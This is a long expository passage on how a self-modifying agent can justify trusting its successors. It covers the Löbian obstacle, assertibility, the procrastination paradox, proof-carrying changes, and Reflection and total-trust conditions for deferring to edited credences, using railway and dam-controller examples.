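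Assume that T proves Prov(φ) → φ, and consider what would follow if L had a proof. T would then prove Prov(L) → φ, because L is equivalent to it. T would also prove Prov(L), since checking a proof is a calculation and T can reproduce any calculation. From these two statements, T would prove φ. This reasoning is simple enough to formalise inside T, so T proves

Prov(L) → Prov(φ).

Combined with the assumption, this gives Prov(L) → φ. That statement is equivalent to L, so T proves L. Since L has a proof, T also proves Prov(L), and φ follows.

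The statement φ can be anything, including "turning every signal green leads to G". So if T proved the soundness principle for every action, it would prove that turning every signal green prevents collisions, and the program could do it. The same is true of any other action. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a theory which proves its own consistency is inconsistent, is the special case in which φ is "0 = 1".

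A program that acts only when a formal theory T proves the action is safe faces the *Löbian obstacle*. To approve a successor that also relies on proofs in T, the program needs T to include the principle that whatever T proves is true. If T lacks this principle, the program cannot approve its successor. If T has it, Löb's theorem implies that T proves every statement, so the program will approve every action, however harmful.

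### What the obstacle rules out

The program can't use this argument to prove that an edit to its inference machinery leads to G, even if the edit is the mildest possible one and keeps every axiom and rule of inference. The program would have the same trouble with an exact copy of itself running on a new computer.

The program also can't approve a successor whose theory, T⁺, is T plus one new axiom. T can prove that every proof in T is also a proof in T⁺. So if T could prove that whatever T⁺ proves is true, it could prove the same about itself, and Löb's theorem would apply again. This holds even if the new axiom only states that T is sound, which the designers already believe.

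The obstacle applies only when the case for an edit depends on the successor's proofs being right. If an edit replaces a slow sorting routine with a fast one, T can prove that both return the same list for every input. An agent that asked only whether an edit would make things worse could approve the edit based on this proof, and could approve an exact copy of itself on similar grounds. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent, however, requires a proof that the edit leads to G. Comparing the old and new versions also doesn't help with a successor that will find proofs its predecessor would never have found, which is the usual reason for wanting a successor.

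A small game shows how an agent's inability to prove its own theory consistent can change what it does. Each day, the current version of a program can stop, wreck the machine, or continue and hand over to the next version. Stopping is worth 0 and wrecking −10. Continuing is worth 1/2 on the first day, 1/4 on the second and so on, plus whatever the next version gets, so the total is 1 if every version continues. Each version goes down a list of claims, such as "continuing is worth at least 0.9", and acts on the first one that is provable in Peano arithmetic (PA).

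Suppose the list starts with the false claim "wrecking is worth at least 1". PA could prove this only if it were inconsistent, in which case it would prove everything. So no version will wreck the machine. But today's version can't prove that PA is consistent, so it can't rule out that tomorrow's version will find a proof of the false claim and act on it. Today's version therefore finds no proof that continuing is worth anything, and it stops.

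In this game, an agent's confidence in its successors depends on the order of the claims in each version's list. If every list starts with the claim about continuing, suitably scaled for later days, Löb's theorem has the opposite effect. Suppose PA proved that all versions continue. Every version would then find a proof of the claim at the top of its list and continue. PA can formalise this argument, so it proves "if PA proves that all versions continue, then they do". By Löb's theorem, PA proves that they all continue.

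### Acting on another machine's proof

The obstacle also affects much simpler tasks than building a successor. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, by the mathematician Nik Weaver, describes a machine M that may perform a certain action once it has established a statement A. M builds an assistant to look for proofs in M's own theory, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. M knows exactly how the assistant works, but the report establishes only that A has a proof. M still has to get the proof and check every line, although it knows the proof will pass. Weaver writes that "evidently M cannot even trust itself", since the same problem arises when M finds its own short argument that A has a proof but the proof itself would be astronomically long.

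The designers could handle both cases by letting M act on Prov(A) as well as on A, but this would not solve every case. Suppose M must show that a timetable is safe on every day n. M might prove that, for each n, it could prove the timetable safe on day n, and still be unable to prove that the timetable is safe on all days.

Suppose a consistent theory includes PA and has axioms that a computer can list. Even if the theory proves that it can prove a claim for each number n, it can't always conclude that the claim holds for every n. Consider the claim "n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1", where the proof is in the theory itself. If n is not such a code, a calculation confirms the claim. If n is such a code, the theory is inconsistent and proves everything, including the claim. The theory can carry out this argument itself, so it proves that it can prove the claim for each n. If it could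 then conclude that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1, it would prove its own consistency, which is impossible by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

M might also prove "A or Prov(A)" without being able to prove either half. Either half should be enough, yet M may not act. Telling M to ignore every mention of proof would be worse. PA proves that if it proves its own consistency, then it also proves 0 = 1. Removing the references to proof turns this true statement into "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which means that PA is inconsistent.

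### Weaker successors

A theory can prove the soundness of a weaker theory, so an agent could give each successor a weaker theory than its own. Start with a base theory T₀. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same principle for T₁, and so on. An agent using T₅ can approve a successor using T₄, which can approve one using T₃, but an agent using T₀ can't approve any further successor of this kind. An agent that starts with T₁₀₀₀ can make a thousand edits, which last about six weeks if it edits itself every hour.

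An infinite starting point doesn't solve the problem. Let T_ω contain the axioms of every theory in the series. An agent using T_ω can approve a successor that uses any one of these theories, but it has to pick one. Even if it picks the trillionth, each later successor must use an earlier theory until none are left. The ordinals extend the counting numbers to ω and beyond, but starting from a larger ordinal doesn't help, because every descending sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps.

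The agent also loses knowledge as it steps down. Logicians illustrate this with a game in which Hercules fights a hydra, a tree with a head at the end of each branch. When he cuts off a head, the hydra can grow new copies of part of the tree, yet he always wins, whichever heads he chooses. PA can prove this for hydras of any given height but not for all heights at once. PA plus the principle that whatever PA proves is true can prove it for all heights, because it can show that PA has a proof for each. An agent that moves from this stronger theory to PA can no longer prove that Hercules always wins.

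### Theories that do not weaken

One could keep the theories from weakening by arranging them in an endless series. Each theory, U₀, U₁, U₂ and so on, would contain all of T and the principle that whatever the next theory proves is true. An agent using any of these theories could then approve a successor using the next one, and no theory would directly affirm its own soundness.

In this simple form the series is inconsistent. Raising every index in a U₀ proof by one turns it into a U₁ proof, and U₀ can prove that this always works. U₀ can therefore prove that U₁ proves every statement about trains that U₀ does. Since U₀ also contains the principle that what U₁ proves is true, it can prove its own soundness for statements about trains. By Löb's theorem, U₀ then proves all such statements, including the false ones.

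Yudkowsky and Herreshoff repaired the series by adding a condition: U_n asserts that the next theory is sound unless the number n encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the standard axioms of set theory. An agent can check any particular n by calculation, so each agent can still approve the next. But if T is PA, it can't prove that the condition holds for every n, since that would amount to proving ZF consistent. The step that raises all the indices therefore fails.

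An agent that adopts U₀ so that it can approve its later edits also takes on the belief that ZF is inconsistent. Hardly any mathematician believes this, and as far as anyone knows it is false. The belief follows because adding to U₀ the assumption that the condition holds for every n would give the simple series again, and with it a contradiction. U₀ therefore proves that the condition fails for some n, which means that it proves ZF inconsistent.

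Their other construction, *parametric polymorphism*, uses one theory throughout. It adds a symbol κ for a whole number whose value the theory doesn't specify, and for every statement φ it adds the axiom

if κ > 0 and this theory proves φ, then φ holds with κ − 1 in place of κ.

The railway program would now act only if it could prove that its action keeps the trains apart for κ steps. When a successor using the same theory proves that its action is safe for κ steps, the program can conclude only that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps. But handing over took one step, so the total is κ, as the program's own rule requires.

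The condition κ > 0 is essential. Replacing κ with κ − 1 doesn't change a statement that doesn't mention κ, so if the theory could prove that κ is positive, it would prove its own soundness for all such statements, and Löb's theorem would apply in full. The program doesn't need a proof that κ is positive, because a plan is trivially safe for zero steps.

We can show by induction that this theory is consistent. If κ is 0, the new axioms are true because their condition fails. If they are true when κ is some number n, then everything the theory proves is true when κ is n, which is what the axioms require when κ is n + 1. So κ could be any whole number. A person looking at the theory from outside can conclude that the program's plans are safe for any number of steps, but the program can prove them safe only up to a limit that it has no way to learn. It is also unclear what this limit corresponds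 to in the world.

### Assertibility in place of truth

Weaver instead replaces the claim that a provable statement is true with the claim that it is *assertible*, meaning it has a perfect rational justification. He gives this notion precise axioms, the most important of which is *capture*, the axiom that if φ, then φ is assertible. He leaves out the converse, *release*, under which every assertible statement would be true. Assuming release would mean assuming that every justification is sound, including any that relied on release itself.

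The resulting system can handle a sentence L that amounts to "L is not assertible". Suppose L. Then L is not assertible, but by capture it is, which is a contradiction. So L is false. With release, it would follow that L is not assertible, because if it were, it would be true. But L amounts to just that, so L would be both true and false. Without release, the argument stops at the conclusion that L is false. The system must also drop the rule that every statement about assertibility is either true or false, because that rule would lead to a contradiction by a different argument.

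Weaver proves that a theory extended in this way can show that all its theorems are assertible and that its own consistency is assertible. He also proves that if the original axioms of arithmetic are true, the extended theory never proves a false arithmetical statement and never proves that one is assertible. It is not enough for the original axioms to be consistent. He shows that extending PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent gives a consistent theory that proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

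The designers complete the solution with a rule that if A permits an action, then "A is assertible" permits it too. The machine M can now act on its assistant's report, because anything that has a proof is assertible. The rule also settles the timetable case and the case of "A or Prov(A)". But M still can't derive A. The designers decided, outside M's theory, to let it act on something weaker.

Approving a successor remains harder, because M has to endorse all of the successor's future judgements together. Weaver suggests letting the successor think but not act, as an assistant, or restricting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. A designer who wants successors that act can use layers of assertibility. "G is assertible" has one layer, "it is assertible that G is assertible" has two, and so on. The first agent acts only if it can prove that its action makes G assertible to κ₁ layers.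 The second agent follows the same rule with κ₂ layers, where κ₁ = κ₂ + 1. Whatever has a proof is assertible, so the second agent's proof adds one layer and gives the first agent the κ₁ layers it needs.

For the line of agents to continue forever, κ₂ must exceed κ₃ by one, κ₃ must exceed κ₄ by one, and so on. No ordinary whole numbers can satisfy all these equations, because κ₁ would have to be larger than every whole number. Any finite set of the equations has a solution, such as 4, 3, 2, 1 for the first four values. A proof of a contradiction could use only finitely many of the equations, so adding them all to a consistent theory keeps it consistent. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number, and he doubts that the problem has any solution without a device like this.

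### The procrastination paradox

A sequence of agents may achieve nothing even if each can approve its successor. Suppose the railway program's goal is to order a replacement for a worn rail on some day, with no deadline. Placing the order takes a little effort, so the program waits if it can prove that waiting also achieves the goal. Assume that each day's version can prove that the next day's theory is sound.

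On Monday, the program reasons that Tuesday's version will take some action, since it can always place the order itself. It also reasons that Tuesday's version will take only an action it has proved will lead to the order going out, and that its proofs are sound. Monday's version concludes that the order will go out even if it waits, so it waits. Tuesday's version waits because it reasons the same way about Wednesday's, and so does every later version. The order therefore never goes out, even though every version has a proof that it will.

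The reasoning would be correct if the program had a deadline. If it ran for only a hundred days, the last version would have no successor and would have to place the order, so the other ninety-nine could safely wait. Without a last day, each version is confident that the order will be placed only because the next version is.

*The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about every infinite series of this kind. If each theory contains PA and proves the next one sound, then all of the theories have only *nonstandard models*. A model of a theory is a structure in which its axioms are true. A nonstandard model of arithmetic contains 0, 1, 2 and so on, plus extra numbers larger than all of these. In such a model the order does go out, on a day whose number is one of the extra ones. The theories are consistent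 if they have any models, but none of them is true of the ordinary numbers, which people use to count days.

The series that relies on set theory, for example, proves that some number codes a contradiction in ZF. If ZF is consistent, only an extra number could do so. The theorem doesn't apply to parametric polymorphism, in which the theory never proves its own soundness outright and κ can be an ordinary number.

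The same problem arises when an agent can put off a belief edit. Suppose the railway program has an axiom that overstates the braking power of freight trains, and its goal requires only that some version eventually corrects it. Each version could leave the correction to the next, which it has good reason to trust, and the axiom would never be corrected.

### Demanding a safety proof with every change

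The Löbian obstacle looks artificial to many programmers. In a 2013 online discussion, a graduate student with experience of program verification objected that an agent can choose edits that are easy to reason about. It might divide the possible states of the world into finitely many groups, list every possible transition between groups, and check the new program against this list. Such a check always finishes. More generally, the student suggested requiring a proof of safety for every modification. The agent would have to forgo safe modifications that have no such proof, but this seemed a small loss.

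A researcher then working on the obstacle replied that this requirement is where the problem starts. The railway program already refuses to hand over without a proof of safety, and it can't find one for a successor that follows the same rule. It fails to approve one particular successor whose design it understands completely, so the difficulty isn't that some facts about programs are undecidable, meaning that no general procedure can settle them.

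The researcher also pointed out that the student's own argument for the proposal used a step that the program cannot take. Anyone who calls the rule safe reasons that the program accepts only changes with a safety proof, and that a change with a safety proof is safe. The second claim goes from "there is a proof" to "it is true". A program judging a successor that uses the same rule needs the same step, but Löb's theorem rules it out.

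The student accepted that an agent can't approve an edit merely because the edited self will prove its own actions safe, but doubted that an agent would ever need to rely on that argument, pointing out that programmers verify programs by examining what they do. They might show, for example, that a counter falls on every pass through a loop and so must reach zero. The researcher answered that this works for the next program in a line but not for the millionth. The 999,999th program would have designed that one, perhaps using principles that no human understands. The only available argument would be the general one that each program builds only safe successors because a safe program built it.

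The difficulty depends largely on whether an agent has to vouch for its distant successors in advance. If it can examine the new code for each edit as it comes up, ordinary verification may be enough for many edits. The difficulty also depends on whether the agent needs the certainty of proof at all. The researcher thought that people avoid the obstacle because they don't reason by formal proof, but that they also don't reach the confidence a long series of edits would require. Demski and colleagues report Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning.

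### Program changes that carry proofs

Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes requiring programs that modify themselves to supply a proof with each change, much as the student had suggested. Computer scientists call a program's ability to inspect and modify itself *reflection*. They built many reflective programming languages in the 1980s and 1990s, but found them almost impossible to reason about because a program could change the meaning of its own instructions while running. Amin argues that reflection deserves another attempt because proof checkers now work on large programs and language models can propose a change together with a proof.

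The proposal divides the work between a *proposer*, which may be a person, a language model or a search program, and a *gate*, which checks the evidence before the change takes effect. Because the gate rejects a change whose proof is faulty, people have to trust only the gate, which should therefore be small and mechanical.

Amin's main example is a tower of interpreters, which are programs that run other programs. A user's program runs on the first interpreter, which runs on a second, and so on. One component of the first interpreter determines what happens when a program applies one thing to another, such as "+" to 1 and 2. The user's program can request a replacement for this component. Under the gate's policy of *conservative extension*, the new version may add behaviour but must preserve existing behaviour.

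The gate accepts a change that lets programs apply a number as if it were an instruction to multiply. Afterwards, applying 2 to 3 and 4 gives 24, and applying "+" to 1 and 2 still gives 3. The gate rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because "+" applied to 1 and 2 would then give 6, so there is no proof that the change is a conservative extension. The program can change the gate's policy only if another gate, one level higher in the tower, approves.

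The Löbian obstacle doesn't block these approvals. The gate is given the new component and a complete proof about it, and checks the proof line by line, as Weaver's machine could do with its assistant's work. It doesn't have to conclude that a later gate's proofs will be right. The guarantee also survives a long series of changes, because if each version preserves the behaviour of the one before it, the last preserves the behaviour of the first. But each guarantee assumes that the gate itself works correctly, which the gate doesn't prove. If the program changes a gate's policy, the old guarantee continues to hold only if the new policy is strict enough to maintain it. Amin leaves open the proof theory of such repeated reflection, among other questions.

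Such proofs can cover properties that depend only on the code and a precise specification. Amin's examples include proofs that a program never crashes, that it handles each type of data correctly, and that a rewritten program is equivalent to the original. For a belief edit, a proof could show that a faster routine returns the same credences as the old one, that the credences of exclusive and exhaustive hypotheses still add to 1, or that no hypothesis has dropped to zero. These proofs could be very useful to an agent that wants to prune its hypotheses or speed up its calculations.

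Proofs can't establish that a new belief is true of the world unless the agent's axioms already imply it. Requiring conservative extension, in particular, rules out the edits that an agent with false beliefs most needs. For example, the dam controller with the mistaken flood credence of 0.01 needs an edit that multiplies it by ten. The gate would block this edit, just as it blocks one that doubles every result, because both change existing answers. A proof that the new answer is better would need premises about how often the river floods, which have to come from the river's records.

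## When to defer to the beliefs one would have after the edit

An agent can also judge an edit by how accurate it expects the new credences to be, regardless of the decisions they later inform. To do this, it needs a measure of accuracy and must decide how much to trust credences it cannot foresee.

### Scoring a credence

A *scoring rule* gives each credence a penalty that depends on what happens. Under the *Brier score*, the penalty is the squared difference between the credence and the truth value, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. A credence of 0.3 in a flood gets a penalty of 0.7² = 0.49 if the flood comes and 0.3² = 0.09 if it doesn't.

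An agent whose credence is p expects a credence of c to get the penalty

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The term p(1 − p) is the same for every c, and (c − p)² is zero only if c equals p. The agent therefore expects a lower penalty from its own credence than from any other. At a credence of 0.1, the dam controller expects a penalty of 0.09. Moving to 0.3 would raise the expected penalty to 0.13.

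A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if every agent expects its own credence to do better than any other named credence. Some natural measures, such as the plain distance from the truth, lack this property. Under that measure, the controller would expect a penalty of 0.18 from its credence of 0.1 and only 0.10 from a credence of 0, so it would want to become certain that there will be no flood without having learned anything. In *Deference Done Better* (2021), Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues note that virtually all the major results about accuracy require strict propriety.

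The comparison comes out differently for a credence that the agent can describe but not name. "0.3" is the same number whether or not a flood is coming, while "the credence I will have after tonight's report" may be high on flood nights and low on dry ones. If the controller weighs the reports of the 90 per cent reliable routine by Bayes's rule, its credence is 0.5 after a "flood" report, which comes on 18 per cent of nights, and about 0.012 otherwise. The expected penalty is

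0.18 × 0.25 + 0.82 × 0.012 ≈ 0.055

This is well below 0.09, so the edit passes even though the controller doesn't know which credence it will end up with.

An edit can worsen the expected Brier score and still improve a decision. If the edited self treats every report as certain, its penalty is 1 whenever the report is wrong, so its expected penalty is 0.10. That is worse than the 0.09 expected without the edit, yet obeying the reports would improve the controller's choice about the gates. The same edit would do harm if the controller were deciding whether to evacuate the town, at a cost of 12, to avoid a loss of 20. With a credence of 0.1 in a flood, the controller would not evacuate and would expect to lose 2. The edited self would evacuate after every "flood" report and miss one flood in ten, for an expected loss of 0.18 × 12 + 0.01 × 20 = 2.36. An agent that doesn't know which decisions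 it will face needs a more general reason to defer.

### Reflection

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle called *Reflection*. For every claim A and every number x,

P(A | my later credence in A will be x) = x

An agent that satisfies Reflection treats its later self as an expert. Its present credence equals the average of the credences it might come to have, weighted by how likely each one is. The controller that weighs reports by Bayes's rule satisfies Reflection, since 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.012 ≈ 0.1. Skyrms's condition for learning is the same equation applied to all of an agent's later credences together.

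Van Fraassen defended Reflection with a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that each look fair to the agent when it makes them but together are sure to lose money. A case from the philosopher David Christensen shows how this works. The imaginary drug LSQ gives people a credence of 0.99 that they can fly by flapping their arms. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.01 that she can fly, with or without the drug, and thinks there is an even chance that someone will slip it to her tonight. A bookmaker offers her three bets:

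1. She sells him, for 1 cent, a ticket that pays $1 if she can fly. The sale is cancelled if she doesn't get the drug.
2. She bets 49 cents at even odds that she will get the drug.
3. If she does get it, she buys a ticket like the one she sold, for 99 cents.

She ends up 49 cents worse off with or without the drug. Without it, she loses 49 cents on the second bet. With it, she wins 49 cents on that bet but loses 98 cents on the tickets, whose payouts cancel.

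According to Reflection, she should avoid the loss by having a credence of 0.99 that people can fly, on the supposition that she will have that credence tomorrow. But swallowing a drug is no evidence that people can fly. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) collects six kinds of counterexample, including this one.

An agent also has no reason to defer to its later beliefs when they will differ only because it has forgotten something. In an example from William Talbott, a person is eating spaghetti and expects to forget the meal. Later she will remember only that she has spaghetti on one evening in ten, so her credence that she had it tonight will be 0.1. If she followed Reflection, she would adopt 0.1 now, with the plate in front of her. Similarly, a program may do well to delete old records to free memory, but the planned deletion gives it no reason to doubt the records while it still has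 them.

Van Fraassen (1995) observed that most of the critics' examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who knew that the sirens' song would impair his judgement. Van Fraassen replied with a more general version of the principle and a defence that doesn't rely on Dutch books.

### Correcting for a faulty later self

Briggs keeps Reflection for agents who are certain that they will update by Bayes's rule and that the evidence they update on will be true. Given a few idealising assumptions, such as perfect knowledge of one's present credences, Reflection then follows from the laws of probability. For example, a scientist who expects to find good evidence against her discovery within three months should already doubt it, because she foresees a change of mind that she would endorse.

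Few agents can be certain of their future reasoning, so Briggs adds a correction, called *Distorted Reflection*:

P(A | my later credence in A will be x) = x − D

D is the amount by which the agent expects x to exceed the credence that its evidence will support. To calculate D, the agent lists the bodies of evidence it might have when its credence is x. For each one, it calculates x minus the credence that Bayes's rule would support. It then averages these differences, weighting each by the probability of that body of evidence given that the credence will be x.

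In an example from Briggs, you are 90 per cent certain that Persi, an eloquent magician, knows how a fair coin landed. If he doesn't know, he will guess, and either way you know he will convince you completely of whatever he reports. If he reports heads, he is right with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, but your credence will be 1. D is therefore 0.05, and your present credence in heads, given that you will become certain of it, should be 0.95.

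In a variation, Persi talks faster when he is guessing, but you will be too charmed to take this into account. A slow report of heads supports a credence of 1, while a fast one supports only 0.5. One report in ten is fast, so D is 0.1 × 0.5, again 0.05. The correction is the same whether the later self makes a small error every time or a large one occasionally. For the woman and the drug, D is 0.98, which brings 0.99 back down to 0.01.

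D can also be zero because errors cancel. An agent may expect its later self to overrate its evidence as often and as much as it underrates it. The agent will then satisfy Reflection, but only because it can't tell which way its later self will err. Briggs calls this "something of a lucky evidential coincidence".

Distorted Reflection follows from the laws of probability alone. Like Bayes's theorem, it helps by breaking a hard-to-estimate probability into parts that are easier to estimate. It can't serve as a condition for accepting an edit, because every agent with consistent credences satisfies it, even one that has a large D because it expects its edited self to be wrong about everything.

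One of Briggs's counterexamples closely resembles a decision about replacing inference machinery. An agnostic is considering a doctoral programme whose professors all think that people may choose what to believe. She expects to leave it with a credence of 0.9 in God's existence. If the programme would teach her to recognise evidence she now overlooks, she should defer to the beliefs she would have as a graduate. If it would only lower her standards, she shouldn't, and if it would do some of both, she should apply the correction. Briggs concedes that the account can't handle an education that gives her good reasons to question Bayesian updating itself. The correction measures every later belief against Bayes's rule, so an edit that improved on the rule would count as an error.

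According to Briggs, the bookmaker's sure profit reveals *self-doubt* rather than incoherence. An incoherent agent accepts bets that would lose in every possible situation, including those in which it would have believed something else. On a night without the drug, the woman makes only the first two bets, which would have earned her 50 cents if she had been drugged and unable to fly. The bookmaker avoids that loss only because he can count on her drugged self to buy an overpriced ticket, as she herself rightly expects.

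Philosophers have continued to dispute what such bets prove. In *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016), Michael Rescorla notes that arguments from bets made at different times are especially controversial, partly because they seem to support Reflection as well as Bayes's rule. He examines these arguments under a weaker notion of sure loss and with agents that don't fully know their own credences. Van Fraassen replied in *Reflection and conditionalization* (2023).

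### An edited self that is unsure of its own credences

Reflection can fail even when the edited self reasons well. A bounded agent has no complete model of itself, so its edited self may be unsure exactly what its own credences are. Dorst and colleagues call an expert *modest* if it is unsure whether its own opinions are the expert ones.

Let ρ be one complete set of credences that the edited self might have. Supposing that the edited self has ρ, the agent is certain that the edited self has ρ. If the edited self would be only 70 per cent certain that it has ρ, the agent's credence on that question differs from the edited self's, which violates Reflection. An agent therefore can't satisfy Reflection if it thinks the edited self might be modest, meaning unsure of its own credences, however good the edited self's judgement is.

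Adam Elga proposed a repair in *The puzzle of the unmarked clock and the new rational reflection principle* (2013). The agent should adopt the credences that the edited self would have if it learned what its own credences were:

P(A | the edited self has ρ) = ρ(A | the edited self has ρ)

Dorst and colleagues use two small examples to show that Reflection is too strict and Elga's principle too lenient. To adapt them to the dam, suppose the controller's credence in a flood is 0.5 after heavy rain. It considers two edits, each of which would give it one of two credences, depending on whether a flood is coming. The edited self would know about this dependence but couldn't tell which of the two credences it had.

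| Edit | Credence if a flood is coming | Credence if not | Reflection | Elga's principle | Total trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpening | 0.9 | 0.2 | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Inverting | 0.2 | 0.8 | Fails | Holds | Fails |

The controller should want the sharpening edit because the edit brings its credence closer to the truth whether or not there is a flood. Reflection still fails, because if the controller learned that its edited self's credence was 0.9, it would be certain of a flood, not 90 per cent confident. In addition, its possible later credences average 0.55, while its current credence is 0.5.

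The inverting edit produces an anti-expert: offered an even bet on whether a flood was coming, the edited self would pick the losing side every time. Elga's principle still holds, because an edited self that learned its credence was 0.2 could infer that a flood was coming, and so could the controller. But the edited self has to act without that information, and the principle barely constrains the credences the edited self acts on.

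### Total trust

Dorst and colleagues propose a condition between these two. An agent has *total trust* in its edited self if, for every quantity X and every threshold t,

E(X | the edited self's expectation of X is at least t) ≥ t

where E is the agent's own present expectation. X might be the height of the river or the payoff from opening the gates. For a single event, the condition means that if the agent learned only that the edited self's credence was at least 0.8, its own credence would become at least 0.8. It follows that if the agent learned that the edited self's credence was at most 0.2, its own would become at most 0.2.

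The condition allows for modest experts because it uses "at least" instead of "exactly". Total trust permits the case where an edited self learns that it has a high credence in a flood and might then become even more confident, as after the sharpening edit. The inverting edit fails the condition because the controller would learn from a credence of at least 0.8 that no flood was coming.

Dorst and colleagues prove that an agent totally trusts its edited self exactly when it values that self's decisions. This means that, for every possible decision, the agent expects to do at least as well by letting the edited self choose as by making any fixed choice itself.

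With two actions, the argument from trust to value is short. Let X be how much better opening the gates would turn out than keeping them shut. The edited self opens them when its expectation of X is at least zero, and otherwise keeps them shut. By total trust, the agent's own expectation of X in the cases where the edited self opens them is also at least zero. The agent therefore expects letting the edited self choose to be at least as good as keeping the gates shut every night. The same reasoning in reverse shows that it also expects this to be at least as good as opening them every night.

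With more actions, Dorst and colleagues show that total trust must fail if some fixed action beats letting the edited self choose. Among all the credences the edited self might have, they find the largest expected advantage that any action has over the edited self's own plan. The edited self expects an advantage that large only when it is about to choose that action. The action and the plan then coincide, so the real advantage is zero, but total trust requires it to be more than zero.

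Value also implies trust. Suppose the agent expects X to be worth less than t in the cases where the edited self expects it to be worth at least t. Given a choice between X and a fixed sum slightly below t, the edited self would choose X in exactly the cases where the agent thinks the sum is worth more. The agent would therefore rather take the sum every time than let the edited self choose. In the evacuation decision, for example, the edited self treats reports as certain, so after a "flood" report it pays 12 to avoid an expected loss of 20, but the controller would put the expected loss at only 10.

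Total trust has to cover quantities as well as events. Dorst and colleagues used a computer to find a case in which an agent trusts its edited self about every event, even supposing that some other event occurs, but should not let its edited self decide. In the version below, the controller can sign a contract that pays 29 if the river is low, costs 3 if it is normal, and costs 13 if it is high.

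| Whose credences | Low | Normal | High | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller now | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.27 | −0.26 |
| Edited self if the river is low | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 6.90 |
| Edited self if it is normal | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Edited self if it is high | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The edited self would sign regardless of what the river was doing, although the controller expects to lose by signing. Total trust fails because the controller already knows that the edited self's expectation will be at least 0.30, while its own is −0.26.

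More generally, an agent can totally trust its edited self only if its present credences are a weighted average of those the edited self might have. If it expects an edit to raise its credence in a flood whatever the weather, it cannot totally trust the result without first raising its present credence. For the same reason, an agent with a credence of 0.1 cannot totally trust an edit that it knows will change that credence to 0.3.

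Total trust is also related to Dutch books. The bookmaker in the drug example offered the third bet only if the woman had come to believe that she could fly. Dorst and colleagues consider a bookmaker who must offer the same options whatever the later self believes, always including the option not to bet. Such a bookmaker can be sure of a profit exactly when total trust fails. An agent can therefore violate Reflection, as with the sharpening edit, without giving this bookmaker a sure profit.

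### Trust, accuracy and overconfidence

For any quantity, total trust is also equivalent to expecting the edited self's estimate to be at least as accurate as one's own under every strictly proper scoring rule. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) gives a direct proof of a similar result for measures that score all of an agent's estimates together.

An agent should not defer to its edited self just because the edit improves its expected score under one scoring rule. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.4 in some event, and its edited self is equally likely to have a credence of 0.9 or 0.4. When the edited self's credence is 0.9, the event happens 80 per cent of the time, and when it is 0.4, the event never happens. The edit would lower the agent's expected Brier penalty from 0.24 to 0.165. But if the agent were offered a ticket for 85 cents that paid $1 if the event happened,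 the edited self would buy it whenever its credence was 0.9. The ticket would then be worth only 80 cents on average, so the agent would do better never to buy it.

Total trust tolerates some overconfidence. In another example from Dorst and colleagues, the edited self's credence in an event is 1 a quarter of the time, 0.6 half the time, and 0 otherwise. The event always happens when the credence is 1, half the time when it is 0.6, and never when it is 0. Reflection fails because 0.6 is too high. But across all cases where the credence is at least 0.6, the event happens two thirds of the time, so total trust holds for this event. The cases where the edited self is certain make up for the error at 0.6. No higher credence can make up for an error in its highest credence, so total trust does not allow that credence to be too high.

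Suppose that the event would cause a loss of 1 and that preventing it would cause a loss of 0.55. The agent, whose present credence is 0.5, would not prevent it and would expect to lose 0.5. The edited self would prevent it whenever its credence was 0.6 or 1, for an expected loss of about 0.41. The online essay *local trust* makes the same point with a forecaster called Alice, who is overconfident when she gives a probability of 75 per cent. You would not adopt her 75 per cent as your own, but you would do at least as well by letting her choose for you, whatever the stakes.

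As with the routine at the dam, an agent can do better by treating a report as evidence than by simply adopting it. If the agent could read the edited self's credence and correct 0.6 to 0.5 before acting, its expected loss would fall to about 0.39. Total trust in the edited self is therefore not enough reason to adopt new machinery that the agent could run separately.

### What the agent must already believe

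All these conditions concern the agent's present credences about how its edited self's credences will relate to the facts. An agent with no view about the edited self's reliability cannot apply them, and one with a mistaken view may apply them correctly and still accept a bad edit. For example, the controller that mistakes a coin-toss routine for a reliable one will totally trust an edited self that treats the routine's reports as reliable.

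The agent also needs such views on every question that the edit affects. People usually defer to someone only on some subjects, trusting a weather forecaster about rain but not about whether to throw out old bananas. Dorst and colleagues therefore define a local form of total trust, which covers only quantities settled by the answer to a particular question. They prove that an agent has local trust in an expert whenever it values the expert's decisions on that question, and they conjecture the converse. Local trust may be enough if an edit changes only the controller's flood forecasts. Replacing all of its inference machinery would also alter its beliefs about cracks in the concrete and the honesty of its engineers, and a good record on floods is little evidence of accuracy on those subjects.

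Checking for total trust takes a lot of computation. Dorst and colleagues give a geometric test that avoids checking every possible decision, but it requires a list of all the credences the edited self might have. Thirty yes-or-no questions have over a billion possible combinations of answers, and each candidate edited self has a credence in every combination. The theory also treats the agent's own credences as perfectly consistent, which excludes much of the ignorance that makes an edit attractive to a bounded agent.

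*Deference Done Better* leaves open why evidence, chances or a better-informed future self deserve total trust. For an agent that is gradually working out the consequences of mathematical axioms, part of the answer may be how it forms its credences. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes a method that provably satisfies a condition of the same "at least" form, directed at the agent's own later credences.

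## Self-trust with probabilities in place of proofs

The conditions for deference specify what an agent must believe about its later credences before it can rely on them, but not how a bounded agent could reasonably come to believe it. An agent that acts only on proof runs into the Löbian obstacle. *Self-trust*, an agent's present confidence that its later credences will be reliable, is easier to obtain by reasoning with probabilities.

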